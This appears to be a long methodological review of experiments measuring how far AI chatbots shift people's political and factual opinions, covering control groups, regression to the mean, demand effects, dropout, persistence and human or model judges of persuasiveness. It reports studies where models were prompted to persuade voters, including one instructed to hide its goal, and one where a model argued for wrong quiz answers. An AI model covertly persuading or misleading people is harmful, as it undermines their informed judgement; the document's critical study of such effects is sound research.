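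If a chatbot argues against the stance with the person at 80 and for it with the person at 20, both will appear to move 3 points towards the chatbot's side, even if neither reads its messages. At a correlation of 0.8, they would appear to move 6 points. When the persuader always argues for the same side, the fall from 80 and the rise from 20 cancel out in the group's average, but not in results for a subgroup, such as people who opposed the stance at first.

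In Moore and colleagues' PersuasionTrace experiment, GPT-5 chose which side to argue based on each participant's first rating. Regression to the mean alone could therefore produce the 4-point shift among people who barely changed their minds.

Researchers can subtract regression to the mean by using a randomly assigned control group that answers both times, if they score both groups by the same rule. For each control participant, they record which side a persuader would have argued and count movement towards that side. If control participants who start at 80 move 3 points and those who talk to a persuader move 10, the effect is 7 points.

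The formula can't replace a control group, because its assumptions may be wrong. In Frantzi and colleagues' control group, the slope of final on first answers was 1.02, so answers did not drift towards the middle, even though their correlation of 0.94 seemed to predict a slight drift. Final answers must have been slightly more spread out than first ones, perhaps because these participants recorded a statement of their own views in between.

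### Counting changed answers without a control group

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) shows how hard it is to interpret a raw change in people's answers. In the study, 200 people answered five yes-or-no questions on Israeli policy, then either discussed the questions on the messaging app Telegram with a person or a GPT-4 chatbot, or read short paragraphs about them written by a person or the chatbot. The four groups changed between 18% and 24% of their answers, and Havin and Kleinman conclude that all four conditions shifted opinions.

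The evidence for this conclusion was that the confidence intervals excluded zero. But the share of changed answers can't be negative, so any inconsistency in people's answers pushes it above zero. If one answer in ten were a random slip each time, people would change 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of their answers without any persuasion. The count also includes changes away from the partner's position. The experiment found no clear difference between people and chatbots, or between talking and reading, but we would expect that result whether all four worked equally well or none of them worked.

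The same data allowed a better test. The researchers assigned the chatbot's opinions at random, so chance decided whether it agreed with a participant on a given question. If attitudes changed more often after the chatbot disagreed with participants than after it agreed, that would be evidence of persuasion. Havin and Kleinman found this pattern, particularly in live conversations with the chatbot, but less consistently when people only read its paragraphs.

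### The large experiments

The largest of these experiments compared 19 language models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to a model about one of 707 political stances. They measured the effect by comparing participants' average final opinion with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For the four leading models in their last experiment, the effect ranged from 8.6 to 11.8 points on a 0–100 scale. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points more.

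The researchers needed a very large sample to compare versions of an AI persuader. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of about 8.5. Halving the size of the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a difference of 0.43 points takes roughly 400 times as many people as detecting an effect of 8.5.

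Lin and colleagues' election experiments compared an AI that supported one candidate with an AI that supported the rival, and included no neutral conversation. The 2.9-point gap in the United States therefore combines the effects of both AIs. If they were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points. The gaps were about 10 points in Canada and Poland. When the researchers told the AIs not to use facts and evidence, the gaps shrank to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

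Because each person was randomly assigned to an AI, regression to the mean does not distort these gaps. But the design can't show how much each AI contributed to them, so Lin and colleagues had to estimate that from before-and-after changes, which have the problems described above.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used a different outcome to compare newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They recorded agreement on a five-point scale, then reduced it to whether a person supported the policy. The two experiments included 19,145 Americans in total. The control group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page, so it was not an active control.

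In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted at most a minute, while the typical chat ran for seven turns, so the difference doesn't show that AI makes better arguments.

In the second experiment, the chatbots always argued against the participant's first answer. Chen, Kalla and Le estimated effects separately for people who had supported and opposed each policy, so the comparison with the control group accounts for regression to the mean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support by 26.2 points when it argued for a policy and lowered it by 11.8 points when it argued against one. Because the participant's first answer determined which side the model argued, the model may be better at arguing for these policies, or opponents may be easier to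 persuade than supporters. Assigning the side at random would help to separate the two explanations.

In the second experiment, the effects averaged over both policies and both sides were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The standard errors of 2.9 to 5.1 points include differences between policies and sides that affected all four models, so they overstate the uncertainty about how the models rank. On the minimum wage alone, the order was the same and each standard error was 1.4 points. Claude's 6-point lead over Grok on that policy is clear, but its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance.

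In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with human persuaders, these were the effects on agreement compared with the neutral chat:

| Persuader | Points above control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

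When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6).

Random assignment keeps these comparisons fair only if people stay to give a final answer. In the first two experiments, 4% to 5% did not, and more of them dropped out of conversations with human persuaders than out of those with the AI or the neutral chat. If the human persuaders had annoyed the people who left, the remaining answers would make human persuaders look better than they were. Dropout could also make them look worse. The researchers recalculated the AI's lead under the least favourable assumptions about who was missing, and it remained above zero.

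The experiments differ in so many ways that their headline numbers are not a ranking:

| Experiment | People | Outcome | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 models (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | 76,977 | Agreement, 0–100 | No persuasive conversation | 8.6 to 11.8 points for four leading models |
| US election (Lin and colleagues) | 2,306 | Preference between two candidates, 0–100 | AI supporting the rival | 2.9 points |
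| Canadian election (Lin and colleagues) | 1,530 | Same | Same | 10.0 points |
| Polish election (Lin and colleagues) | 2,118 | Same | Same | 9.9 points |
| Newer models (Chen, Kalla and Le) | 6,157 in the second experiment | Share supporting a policy | Unrelated video or blank page | 11.8 to 18.7 percentage points |
| AI against human persuaders (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 4,055 | Agreement, 0–100 | Neutral chat | 13.9 points for AI |

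Participants may also answer to please the researchers, and those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Opinions that move without instructions to persuade

Frantzi and colleagues tested whether a chatbot changes people's opinions when its prompt doesn't tell it to persuade them. They asked 616 British adults to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism has not gone far enough (0) or has gone too far (10). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group instead recorded a short statement of their views. The researchers assigned GPT-4o one position, the opposite position, or no position.

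Answers in the control group were very stable (correlation 0.94). Compared with that group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when GPT-4o was assigned that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned the other. With no assigned position, it moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" (standard error 0.14). This last shift equals 3.7 points on a 0–100 scale, more than the gap in the US election experiment.

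Frantzi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o itself leans one way on feminism. Comparison with the control group can't show whether this is true, because its members neither talked to an AI nor spent ten minutes answering questions about feminism. Either experience could have shifted attitudes in the same direction. A fairer test would add one group that discussed feminism with a human interviewer and another that talked to the same AI about something else. The finding is also limited to one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

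Even so, the result matters for the choice of control, because a chatbot that discusses the same issue can move opinions without being instructed to persuade. If Frantzi and colleagues had used theirs as the control, the measured effect of arguing that feminism has gone too far would have risen by 0.37 points, from 0.38 to 0.75. The effect of arguing the opposite would have fallen by the same amount, from 0.96 to 0.59. A chat on an unrelated subject avoids this distortion.

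### One result in different units

The size of an effect in points depends on the scale. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment that recorded opinions from 1 to 7, where one step is equivalent to about 17 points on a 100-point scale. An average effect equivalent to 10 points would come from some people moving a whole step and others not moving.

Dividing effects by a standard deviation puts results from different scales in the same units, but researchers have to say which standard deviation they used. In the US election experiment, final preferences had a standard deviation of about 42 points, because most people were close to one end of the scale or the other. Divided by that, the effect of 2.9 points is 0.07 standard deviations. The variation left after accounting for first answers had a standard deviation of about 10.5 points, which makes the same effect 0.27. (Both standard deviations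 are estimates from the published regression.) The 0.27 reflects how easily the experiment could detect the effect, while the 0.07 shows how large the effect was compared with the differences between people.

Readers may care more about how many people changed sides. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of those who first opposed the stance supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of human persuaders. This sounds more dramatic than the AI's lead of several points on a scale, though both results come from the same conversations.

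The share who switch sides depends heavily on where people start. Suppose a chatbot moves every opponent up by 10 points. If they all start at 45, they all cross the midpoint of 50 and count as switching, but if they all start at 30, none do. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counts as a switch, even though a much larger move from 5 to 45 does not. Some people near the midpoint will also cross it through random error, so the 48% does not measure the AI's effect. The AI's lead of 16.5 percentage points over the human persuaders is a fairer measure, because both groups include people who cross through random error.

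In the *Peer Review File* (2025) for the election experiments, an anonymous referee argued for counting how many people switched candidates, because a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed little. Lin and colleagues' supplement also reports voting choice. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher when the AI supported her than when it supported Trump, and Trump's share was 2.2 points higher when the AI supported him. So the small average shift included some changed votes, or at least changed answers about voting.

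The political communication researchers Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who reviewed the article, questioned the use of a single scale between the two candidates, because a person who answers 50 may like both, dislike both or have no interest in either. Separate ratings would show whether the AI made the candidate it argued for more popular or the rival less popular.

### When there is no room to move

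Someone who gives the highest possible agreement rating before a conversation cannot give a higher one afterwards. This ceiling effect makes persuaders look less effective on popular stances and narrows the measured difference between good and bad persuaders. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those with fairly high initial agreement (the 75th). The researchers note that people who already agreed had less room to change.

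The ceiling is easier to see in Lin and colleagues' question about how likely people were to vote. At least half of the Trump supporters began at 100%. Compared with the AI supporting Harris, the AI supporting Trump raised the likelihood by only 0.8 points among them, but by 4.0 points among his less certain supporters.

Before-and-after changes are especially misleading for people who start at the top of the scale, because random error can only move their scores down. In Canada, supporters of Mark Carney who had been completely certain to vote became 1.2 points less certain after an AI urged them to support him. This drop doesn't show that the AI put them off voting. Lin and colleagues attribute a similar drop in Poland to regression to the mean.

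One remedy is to exclude people whose first answers are at the top of the scale, which keeps the comparison fair if researchers do so in every group. Lin and colleagues used another in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. They assigned strong opponents and strong supporters either to a control group or to an AI that argued against their position, so that everyone who talked to the AI had room to move. Compared with the control groups, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalization, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. People with less extreme views talked to an AI that argued for one side or the other, and the two groups' final answers differed by 22.7 points. Because that difference compares two opposing AIs rather than one AI with a control group, it doesn't show that moderates were easier to persuade.

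## Whether the measured shift is genuine and lasts

An active control group lets researchers separate persuasion from regression to the mean and from the effect of simply chatting. The remaining difference may still not be a change of mind. Some participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, and others may stick to their first answer, drop out or let a chatbot reply for them. Even a sincere change may fade within weeks.

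### Answering to please the researchers

A demand effect occurs when participants guess the purpose of an experiment and answer in a way that helps to confirm it. Persuasion experiments seem prone to this, because participants who rate a policy, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and then see the same question again can easily guess the hoped-for answer. Comparing them with a control group that chatted about an unrelated subject doesn't cancel the effect, because the control group gets no hint about which way to change their answers.

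Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tried to produce demand effects on purpose. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants chose between news items from different outlets, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer outlets friendly to their own party. Some participants read nothing about this beforehand, some read a hint and some read the full hypothesis. In another version, different groups read opposite predictions. The quantity of interest was:

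demand effect = treatment effect among people who read the hypothesis − treatment effect among people who did not

When Mummolo and Peterson told some participants in survey experiments what the hypothesis was, they found no sign that those participants changed their answers to support it. They then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on support for war and by about 5 in one on welfare. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, the bonus made no detectable difference.

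One explanation is that participants weren't paying attention. Many could not pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) attributes this objection to a critic named Sood. If the objection is right, the results are less reassuring for chatbot studies, where participants read and reply for several turns and have more chance to notice what the chatbot is meant to persuade them of.

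Small demand effects could also have escaped detection. People who had guessed the hypothesis of one experiment showed a treatment effect about 6 points larger in the next, on a 100-point scale, than people who had not. The difference was not statistically significant, but if it were real and arose entirely because people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, it would inflate an average effect by two or three points. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that demand effects threaten only studies of very small effects. Some persuasion results are that small, including the 2.9-point gap in the US election experiment.

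de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately changed what participants believed the researchers wanted. Across 11 standard tasks, their bounds on demand effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they consider probably modest. The US election gap was about 0.07 standard deviations. A bound is a limit rather than an estimate, and the tasks were not conversations, so this doesn't show that politeness produced the gap. It does show that "modest" is not always small enough to ignore.

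*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, used turnout records to identify the roughly 28% of participants who falsely said they had voted. The effects on political positions were nearly identical among these participants and those who reported accurately. This is evidence against the effects coming from a general wish to look good, though people who exaggerate their own virtues may not be the same people who give the answers they think researchers want.

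### Warnings that reduce the shift

Three experiments gave participants a reason to be wary of a persuasive chatbot before they talked to it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) showed some people the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that developers can prompt language models to persuade and that such models may present information selectively. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told people that ChatGPT was trained on data skewed towards the party they opposed.

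| Experiment | Participants | Average shift without the message | Reduction with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 British adults | 12.6 points out of 100 | About half, to 6.3 points |
| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 Americans | 8.4 points out of 100 | 48% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 Americans | 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale | 28% for the strongest message |

Without a neutral control group, the shifts may include some regression to the mean, but the reductions come from comparing randomly assigned groups.

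These results count against the idea that participants simply report the change they think is expected of them. The card in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment told people which way the chatbot was meant to move them. That should have made it easier for anyone eager to please to give the expected answer, yet the shift halved. A label saying only that they were talking to an AI made no meaningful difference, probably because 98% to 99% of people in every group recognised the chatbot as an AI.

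Orchinik and Rand's second study tests more directly for a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers expect. One group read the general warning, and another read the same warning plus the direction in which the AI would argue. A demand effect should have made the second group shift more. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, a difference that is far from significant. However, each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the study could have missed a small demand effect.

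However, a warning can create its own demand effect. Participants warned about manipulative AI might infer that the researchers hope to see resistance, and oblige them by reporting less change than they feel. Others might hide a real change of mind because they dislike having been manipulated. In either case, the smaller shift measured after a warning would be the less accurate one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign, so participants learned what the campaign wanted, but not necessarily what the researchers wanted.

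Some evidence suggests that the warnings affected how people behaved during the conversation as well as their final answers. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who saw the strongest warning wrote more during the conversation, and a language model rated their replies as more argumentative. This is consistent with people examining the chatbot's arguments more critically, but people who were only acting resistant would also argue more.

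Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the hint after the conversation, just before the final question. They would tell one randomly chosen group that they expect people to move towards the chatbot's side, and another that they expect people to move away from it. Because the conversations would already be over, any difference between the groups would come from how people answered, not from how they had listened.

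### Asking the same question first

Asking people for their answer before the conversation as well as after it makes the estimate of the shift more precise, but people may then stick to their first answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs with and without repeated questions in six studies. The designs tended to give the same results, and the researchers encouraged others to ask the question twice.

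*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports a much larger test, with six experiments in three samples and 13,163 Americans in total. Repeated measurement gave a smaller effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons. In nine of these, the repeated design asked the same question before and after a message, as chatbot studies do, and all nine effects were smaller. The table averages these nine effects over the three samples, with outcomes converted to a 100-point scale.

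| Experiment | Effect, asked only afterwards | Effect, asked before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that foreign aid is about 1% of the US budget | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Telling people which party supports drug imports (effect on the gap between parties) | 11.0 | 6.8 |
| Describing genetically modified organisms favourably or unfavourably | 16.2 | 13.8 |

On average, asking first reduced the effect by about a quarter, from 12 points to 9. Only three of the nine differences were statistically significant on their own, but all nine were in the same direction, which would happen less than 1% of the time if asking first made no difference.

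If the same happens in conversations, before-and-after studies understate the size of persuasion but can still show that it occurs. However, the messages in these experiments were much shorter than a typical chat, and a long conversation could make people forget their first answer or feel more committed to it. In one of Clifford and colleagues' experiments, many students whose answers had changed said that their opinions had not, so they may have forgotten their first answers.

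Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. How far this holds depends on the size of the study. Suppose the true effect is 10 points, answers have a standard deviation of 30, the first and final answers correlate at 0.9, and asking first shrinks the effect by a quarter. The typical error combines bias and chance:

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

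| People per group | Error, asked only afterwards | Error, asked before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |

A larger sample reduces chance error but not the bias from questioning participants before the conversation. The largest chatbot experiments have enough participants that they could question a random subset only at the end, which would show how much the first question affects the results.

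When the same person goes through two conditions, such as a persuasive chat followed by a neutral one, the first conversation may still affect the second answer. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that combining both answers gives a correct average effect only if this carryover is equally large, on average, in both orders. Otherwise the estimate is off by half the difference between the two carryovers. Suppose a persuasive chat moves people 10 points, and 4 of those points remain after the neutral chat that follows. If the neutral chat has no carryover, the combined estimate would be 8 points. Liu and Zhang also advise against using a statistical test for carryover to decide whether to combine the answers, because the test often misses it.

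### Questions that change between surveys

Comparing answers from before and after a conversation measures change only if both questions measure the same thing. Sasaki and Inaba's study of healthy eating, in which an AI character sometimes agreed with the persuader, used questions that measured different things. Before the chat, participants answered the question, "How often do you usually eat three meals a day?" Afterwards, they said how often they would like to. The question on nutritional balance also changed from what people did to what they wanted to do in future.

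The first question measures a habit, while the second measures a wish. Someone who often skips breakfast but has always wanted to stop could answer 2 before the chat and 5 after it, a gain of three points on a five-point scale without any persuasion. The study also chose each conversation's topic from the habits that people had rated 3 or lower, which left plenty of room for the second answer to be higher.

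When the conversation covered both habits, Sasaki and Inaba used whichever answer had changed more. This can make random variation look like improvement. If each answer is equally likely to rise or fall by one point, the average change is zero. But the larger of two independent changes is +1 unless both answers fall, which happens one time in four, so it averages +0.5.

All four versions of the chat used the same questions and scoring rule, so comparisons between versions are more trustworthy than the changes measured within each. The AI character's agreement probably made people express stronger wishes to eat well, but the study can't show how much their attitudes changed from before the conversation.

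### Dropout and automated answers

Unequal dropout can bias even a randomised comparison. In Orchinik and Rand's first study, about 1% of people left after assignment. In the second, 7.9% of the control group left, compared with 10.3% of those who saw the general warning and 11.6% of those who saw the specific one.

The specific warning group lost 3.7 percentage points more people than the control group. If those extra people would have shifted 30 points more than the ones who stayed, their absence would make the average shift about 1.2 points too small. Even this rather extreme assumption explains only about a third of the 3.5-point reduction that the specific warning appeared to cause. Leaving out the specific warning changed the combined reduction across the two studies from 48% to 46%.

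Participants who stay may not write their own answers. Paid survey-takers can paste the chatbot's messages into another language model and copy back its replies. Orchinik and Rand excluded 312 of 2,361 recruits (13%) from their first study and 144 of 1,555 (9%) from their second for failing attention or bot checks. These figures include people who were only careless and leave out any automated respondents who passed, so they are not an estimate of how common the problem is.

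Even a few automated participants could distort a persuasion experiment, because language models can be far easier to persuade than people. If 5% of a group were models that shifted 60 points and everyone else shifted 8, the average shift would be 10.6 points. Comparing this with a control group would not correct the error, because models in that group would not be expected to shift after a neutral chat. Researchers who screen for automation should do so before assigning participants to groups, because a check based on what people write in the conversation could remove different kinds of people from the persuasion and control groups.

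### Paying for correct answers

When people are paid for correct answers, agreeing with a persuader just to be polite can lose them money. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and could earn money for being right. Some took it alone. Others chatted with a human persuader or with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were arguing for.

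| Quiz takers | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time, so Claude's misleading arguments reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Participants lost money by being wrong, which makes it hard to explain the drop as an attempt to please the researchers.

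How strongly payment discourages insincerity depends on how sure people are. Suppose a correct answer earns a bonus *b*, and someone thinks their own answer has a probability *p* of being right. Choosing the other answer to please the persuader has an expected cost of:

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *b* = (2*p* − 1) × *b*

Someone who is 90% sure of an answer gives up 80% of the bonus on average by agreeing with the other answer out of politeness. On the hardest questions, people who had no idea could agree out of politeness without losing any money on average. Payment also can't show that people believed an answer firmly, only that they thought it more likely to be correct.

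This method works for facts but not for most political attitudes, because opinions on issues such as housing policy can't be marked correct or incorrect. In their first study, Orchinik and Rand instead gave participants' opinions a consequence by asking which of two groups, on different sides of the housing debate, should receive $100. They averaged this choice with four ordinary ratings, so the main result doesn't show whether the warning changed where people sent the money.

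The quiz also suggests that persuasion can weaken with repetition. Participants initially followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than human advice, but this lead shrank by about one point per question. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues think participants learned to distrust Claude.

### Weeks and months later

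To find out whether a shift lasts, researchers ask the persuasion and control groups the same question again after a delay. The share that remains is:

persistence = effect at follow-up ÷ effect just after the conversation

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two earlier projects in which effects lasted for weeks: a study of conspiracy beliefs and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with 19 models. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), followed people for longer. A GPT-3.5 chatbot argued for legal kidney markets or free trade, using arguments based on consequences, moral duty, emotion or a story. All four approaches shifted attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained a week later. After seven weeks only the story-based arguments still had an effect, but the combined change across all four approaches persisted at eighteen weeks.

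The last two findings are compatible. Combining the groups makes a small effect easier to detect, so the other arguments may still have had some influence at seven weeks. An effect can also be statistically significant at eighteen weeks even if most of the original shift has faded. If the shift fell from 10 points to 2, the remaining 2 points would still be significant in a large enough study and would count as persistence.

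A shift that lasts for months is evidence against simple politeness, since participants would have to remember the polite answer and give it again, but it doesn't rule politeness out. In the thesis, people who vividly remembered talking to the AI showed more attitude change, but accurate memory of its argument made no difference. Vivid memories may go with deeper persuasion, or they may help people recall what the study was about and repeat the polite answer.

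Studies with follow-ups also lose far more participants than single-session studies. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, invited 2,545 Italians to hold four weekly conversations with a language model. Of these, 814 completed all four, and the analysis covered 770, or 30% of those invited. People willing to spend four weeks talking to an AI may trust it more than most people do. Every participant talked to a model, and the researchers measured opinion change by asking people how much the conversation had altered their views. The results therefore show which participants felt more influenced, but not how much influence the models had or how long it lasted.

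Loss of participants can make an effect look more durable than it is. Suppose a conversation moves everyone by 10 points, and later half of them keep the whole change while the other half return to their original view. The true average is then 5 points. If 80% of the first half answer the follow-up but only 40% of the second half do, the measured average is:

(0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) = 6.7 points

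The study would report that two thirds of the effect lasted, when the true figure was half. Comparing the initial shifts of returning and missing participants would not reveal the error, because everyone in this example initially shifted by the same amount.

Researchers can calculate the range of possible effects by assuming the most extreme answers for everyone who missed the follow-up. On a 100-point scale, that range is 10 points wide if 5% of each group is missing, but 80 points wide if 40% is. When many people are missing, the conclusions therefore depend on assumptions about them. Paying participants more to complete the final survey, or trying harder to reach a random sample of those who didn't return, would reduce that dependence.

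## Human ratings of persuasiveness compared with measured change

Asking people how persuasive a message or dialogue is takes much less time and money than following them for weeks. Their answers measure perceived persuasiveness, which is how persuasive people judge something to be, whether or not it changed anyone's mind. *I understand your perspective* (2026) reports that much of the research on persuasive language models studies such perceptions. It describes one study in which people often rated AI-written vaccination messages as more persuasive than human-written ones, unless a label identified them as AI-written.

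### Three kinds of rater

A rating can come from three sources, each with its own weakness:

- **The persuadee** knows how the conversation felt, but has to guess what they would have thought without it.
- **An outside annotator** reads a conversation aimed at somebody else, and has to imagine that person's reaction or report their own.
- **A model judge** can rate thousands of dialogues cheaply, but has no opinion of its own for the dialogue to change.

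Researchers can ask any rater to score a dialogue's persuasiveness, such as 4 out of 5, or to choose the more persuasive of two dialogues. Choices avoid the problem that some people give high scores to everything. However, they don't show how large the difference is, or whether either dialogue is persuasive at all, because a rater unmoved by both can still pick one.

### The paired choices in Nozue and colleagues' study

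Nozue and colleagues' two annotators also compared two of the fundraising chatbots, ProCoT-p4g (ten persuasion strategies) and ProCoT-rich-desc (31 strategies). They preferred ProCoT-rich-desc in 72.5% of comparisons and ProCoT-p4g in 18.7%, and called 8.8% a tie.

The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.375. Kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

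kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Nozue and colleagues don't publish each annotator's choices, but the combined figures allow an estimate. If both annotators chose wins, ties and losses in those proportions, but at random, they would agree this often:

chance agreement = 0.725² + 0.088² + 0.187² = 0.57

Rearranging the first formula then gives the observed agreement:

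observed agreement = 0.57 + 0.375 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.73

The annotators probably agreed on about 73% of the comparisons. If one annotator chose ProCoT-rich-desc 72.5% of the time, a colleague who always chose it without reading anything would agree with them almost as often. Kappa would be zero in that case, which is why it is more informative than the raw percentage.

A kappa of 0.375 is too low to trust any single judgment of a pair of dialogues. The overall preference is much more reliable. The gap between wins and losses is 54 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points even if the two annotators' choices count as only 300 independent comparisons. But two annotators are a very small sample, and others might have different preferences.

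The gap is also a poor guide to how many more people the preferred chatbot would persuade. In the Japanese test with simulated persuadees, its success rate was only 7 points higher. Both results can be right, because a paired choice counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. A chatbot that was a little better in every dialogue could win every comparison and still raise hardly any more money.

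### Model judges that prefer the first answer

Nozue and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as the judge in a second test, on 1,000 persuasion scenarios from 35 areas of life. The model read part of a dialogue and compared two possible next messages. It preferred ProCoT-rich-desc to ProCoT-p4g in 35.1% of cases, preferred ProCoT-p4g in 25.7%, and rated the two equal in 39.2%. ProCoT-rich-desc had a much smaller lead than it did with human annotators, but the two tests used different material, so the results don't show that o3 was the stricter judge.

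The ties also mean something different, because o3 judged every pair twice, with the order of the messages reversed, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted. This guards against a model favouring a message because of its position. When Yu and colleagues gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT two identical fundraising messages, it chose the one labelled A 95% of the time.

Yu and colleagues dealt with this by randomizing the order of the messages. That makes the comparison fair, but it also makes real differences look smaller. Suppose a judge picks the first message 90% of the time regardless of content, and the better message the other 10%. A chatbot that always wrote the better message would win only 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55% of comparisons. ChatGPT chose GDP-Zero's messages over its own unplanned ones in at most 59% of comparisons, so GDP-Zero's real advantage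 could be larger than that figure suggests. ChatGPT also tended to choose longer messages (correlation 0.29), which random ordering doesn't correct.

A model judge may still predict human ratings of persuasiveness fairly well. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, cites a study in which model and human ratings were fairly correlated. But predicting what people will call persuasive is a different task from predicting whose mind will change. Chen and colleagues tested models on the latter task using forum posts. The models agreed with the real posters only slightly more than chance, and did about equally badly on claims of fact, value and policy.

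### Stable rankings from judges who disagree

Low agreement need not be fatal if there are enough raters. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, make this argument from a study of 22 debaters: 13 computer science students and nine versions of three language models. The debaters argued in pairs about how far the British government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The researchers then showed short extracts from two debates to online workers, who chose the more persuasive speaker or called them equal. For each of the 231 possible pairs of debaters there were six pairs of extracts, and seven people judged each one:

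231 × 6 × 7 = 9,702 judgements

Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.188. It was 0.04 for people's confidence in their choices, so one person's confidence barely predicted how confident another would be about the same choice.

Robinson and colleagues turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater a strength θ and finds the values that best fit this rule:

chance that people prefer *i* to *j* = e^θᵢ ÷ (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

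The researchers also made separate rankings from the choices of women, men, people of different ages and people of different political views. Most of these rankings closely matched the overall one, with an alpha of 0.92 or more. They conclude that rankings can be stable even though individuals disagree.

The arithmetic supports them. If one judgement has reliability α, the average of *k* judgements has a reliability of about:

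*k*α ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)α)

With α at 0.188, seven judgements combined have a reliability of 0.62. Each debater took part in 882 judgements, enough to detect quite small differences despite the noise.

Women's ranking of the debaters closely matched the overall ranking (0.99), but women made 58% of the judgements behind that overall ranking, so the comparison between groups is a weaker test than it looks. Splitting the raters at random into two halves and ranking the debaters separately in each would avoid this overlap.

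Part of the stability also comes from an easy distinction, since all nine model versions ranked above all 13 students. Two rankings that agreed on this but were otherwise random would still score about 0.73 on average. The ranking by people over 70, who made only 174 judgements, scored only slightly higher, at 0.78. The larger groups scored well above 0.73, so they probably agreed on more than placing the models above the students, but the study reports no confidence intervals for any of the rankings.

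Even a perfectly stable ranking could measure the wrong thing, since thousands of people can share a taste for fluent, well-organised text. Robinson and colleagues compared the ratings with a second ranking, based on who won the debates under formal rules of argument. Students took five of the top ten places in the second ranking, including first, and the student whom raters found least persuasive of all came tenth.

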